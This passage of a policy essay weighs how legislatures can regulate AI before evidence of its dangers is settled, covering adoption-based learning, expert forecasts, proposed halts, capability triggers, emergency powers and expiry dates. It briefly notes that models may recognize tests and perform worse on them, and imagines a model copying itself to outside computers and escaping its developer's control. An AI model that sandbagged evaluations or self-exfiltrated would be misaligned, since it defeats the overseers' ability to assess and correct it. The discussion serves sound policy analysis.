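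In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that society learns about the danger just by letting time pass. Gans thinks many harms show up only when people use AI, in which case slower adoption also means slower learning.

He uses a model with two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If society can't learn whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals the harm and society can then switch the AI off, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 39%. If society can't switch it off, immediate full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 15%, although partial adoption can be worthwhile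 above that.

Gans's argument works well for the harms he has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. A regulator who let a few hospitals use a new system might learn more in a year than a committee would in five. But the argument doesn't help with a danger that people could discover only by suffering it.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning to expect. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that laboratories that know more have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully when they disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology. The paper looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, however learning turns out, and finds that a simple rule can work, combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments. For AI, the limit might be a maximum number of users during a trial period.

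### Whether the evidence would come in time

A legislature that waits relies on evidence arriving before the harm does. Many forecasters expect that it will. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

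The median expert also expects AI systems to outperform top professionals in every desk-based occupation around 2050, with a one-in-four chance of this by 2039, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both dates assume that this happens before 2100. On this view, Congress probably has time to see a serious accident and respond.

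One forecast in the same survey gives reason to doubt that there is so much time. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. The experts could still be right about December, but nearly all the progress they expected in eight months had happened within three weeks.

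A serious accident might not settle much either. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, it would be clear that AI agents can do harm, but a skeptic could reasonably say that the shutdown was not evidence about superintelligence. Resolving even the best crux in the 2023 follow-up study would have closed only about 5% of the gap between its two groups. Models also increasingly recognize tests, so a dangerous one might give no clear sign until people were using it.

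Governments also need time to react. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Suppose that 70% of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe would give a clear warning first, but that only half of those warnings would come early enough for a government to pass and enforce a law. A legislature that acts only after a warning then leaves 65% of the risk untouched, 30 percentage points because there is no clear warning and 35 because the warning comes too late. These figures are invented too, and a critic could argue for much better ones, but anyone who wants to wait for proof needs to estimate how likely a warning is and how likely it is to come in time.

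### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in their report. AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which is understandable given its contributors' differing views. Its writing group included Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, and its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu. Several of them have taken conflicting public positions on what governments should do.

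Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should follow scientific evidence and also help to produce it. The best argument for this is that a rule based on a guess can regulate the wrong thing. If the danger turns out to come from small models running on cheap hardware, a law that covers only the largest models will burden their developers without making anyone safer. Its supporters might also stop looking for a better law because they think this one works.

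*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for evidence can delay action. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research on whether smoking causes cancer. Like tobacco companies, AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own products, so a legislature that won't act without evidence gives them a reason not to collect or publish it. The paper cites an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". The firm may be right about the evidence, but it invests in AI companies and would benefit from a standard of evidence that nobody can meet.

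Despite their differences, both sides have reason to support laws that make companies disclose what they know, since evidence-based policy needs evidence and disclosure removes the advantage of hiding it. They would disagree if the evidence were still ambiguous after a few years of disclosure. Someone would then have to decide whether the legislature should wait or act given that ambiguity, and more reports would not settle the question.

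In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the question by recommending policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better protection of hospitals and power networks would qualify, for example, because ordinary criminals attack them too. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to change how they make policy so that they respond faster to new evidence.

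A reader replied under the essay that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor would accept meet this condition, since better-defended hospitals are useful at any level of risk. But a helpful policy may still be insufficient, and a legislature that considers only policies that pay off at zero risk has in effect decided that the risk is low. In the earlier example with three choices, the light law is worth passing at any probability if it also prevents enough damage from ordinary cyberattacks to outweigh its small cost. Yet if there is a 12% chance that AI is dangerous, a legislature that stops at the light law can expect to lose 53 units more than one that passes the strict law.

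### Slowing down or stopping

Some people think time for gathering evidence is running out and want to slow AI development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development between companies, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

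Slowing down is useful only if people learn from the extra time, and in Amodei's plan the evaluators would make that happen. Six extra months could be very informative if outsiders spent them studying an unreleased model, but would teach almost nothing if companies merely waited. An obvious weakness of the proposal is that a leading company stands to gain if everyone agrees to slow down while it is ahead. This doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason for a government, not the companies, to decide how long a delay should last.

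In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping development, perhaps for decades. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and argue that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

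One argument for halting AI development early is that waiting could make a halt impossible to verify. Inspectors can find AI chips today because the chips are expensive and specialized, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. If the hardware spreads or better methods need fewer chips, a government that later wanted to stop might have no way to check that others had stopped. People could also still build superintelligence after a halt, but they couldn't go back after building one and losing control of it.

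This is a serious argument, but the halt would be harder to reverse than it looks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also want to restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise developers could build more capable models without exceeding the training limit. They don't claim to know what scale of training is dangerous, and chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. The halt also depends on other countries taking part. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

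Deciding when the halt should end would also be hard. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports building it. AI researchers are far from agreeing, and their answers in December 2024 varied widely. If nearly all of them had to agree first, the halt might never end, even if the danger had largely passed.

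### Laws that respond to evidence

A legislature can also pass a law whose requirements change as evidence comes in. The mildest version is a duty to report, such as California's 15-day rule for critical safety incidents. Such a law has to define an incident clearly enough that two companies would report the same kinds of events. It should also require companies to report how many comparable tests or uses passed without trouble, so that the agency can calculate a rate. Reporting fails if companies avoid looking for incidents they would have to disclose, or if nobody at the agency has the time or skill to read the reports.

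A capability trigger goes further by setting out in advance what happens when a model can do something dangerous. Suppose a law requires strict safeguards for any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen, the limit in an earlier example. Enforcing it would require a test that different laboratories can repeat with similar results. But in the trial with 153 novices, the results were consistent with the model doing anything from hindering novices to more than doubling their chance of success, so an inspector couldn't tell from them whether the model had reached the limit.

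The law therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. Safeguards would apply if the company had to prove that its model is below the trigger, but not if the regulator had to prove that it is above. This choice could matter more than the exact position of the trigger, and legislators can make it without agreeing on a p(doom). Triggers can also fail because a model performs worse when it recognizes a test, or because the danger comes from an ability that nobody thought to measure.

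Emergency powers are for dangers that develop faster than a legislature can act. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Panelists who expected a restriction soon thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that the danger was already here, and they pointed to EU enforcement powers due to start in August 2026. Those who expected it later thought governments would let companies restrain themselves, and would regulate how people use AI more than whether companies may release it.

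On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued the export-control directive behind the Commerce Department's action against two Anthropic models. The directive suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. It did not count as a restricted release under the panel's question because Anthropic had already released both models.

The directive shows that the executive branch can move quickly with powers it already has. It also shows the limits of using a power that Congress created for something else. Export controls distinguish users by nationality, but an American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner, and a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whoever was using it. An emergency power written for AI could depend on facts that an official can check, such as whether a model has copied itself to outside computers or whether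 its developer has failed to shut it down. Each order could also lapse after 30 days unless a judge extends it. Such a power can still fail if the official acts for political reasons, or acts after people have already copied the model.

Lawmakers can guard against their own mistakes by giving a law an expiry date or a review date. An expiry date ends the law unless the legislature renews it, while a review date only requires someone to reassess it. The choice matters most when a legislature is deadlocked, as the Senate was in September, because a law with an expiry date then lapses while one with a review date stays in force. An expiry date is therefore safer for a rule that could destroy businesses, and a review date is safer for a reporting duty that costs little to comply with.

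In either case, the people who reassess the law need to measure what it cost and whether it changed what companies do, such as how many models they delayed or fixed because of a required test. Counting catastrophes isn't enough, because if five years pass without one, the law may have prevented it or there may never have been any danger. In the earlier example, the power to repeal the law in 2030 raised its expected benefit from $100 billion to $220 billion, but only because everyone knew by then whether AI was dangerous. If half the harm would come before 2030 and the law lapsed that year regardless of what people had learned, its expected benefit would be $100 billion, the same as if it were permanent.
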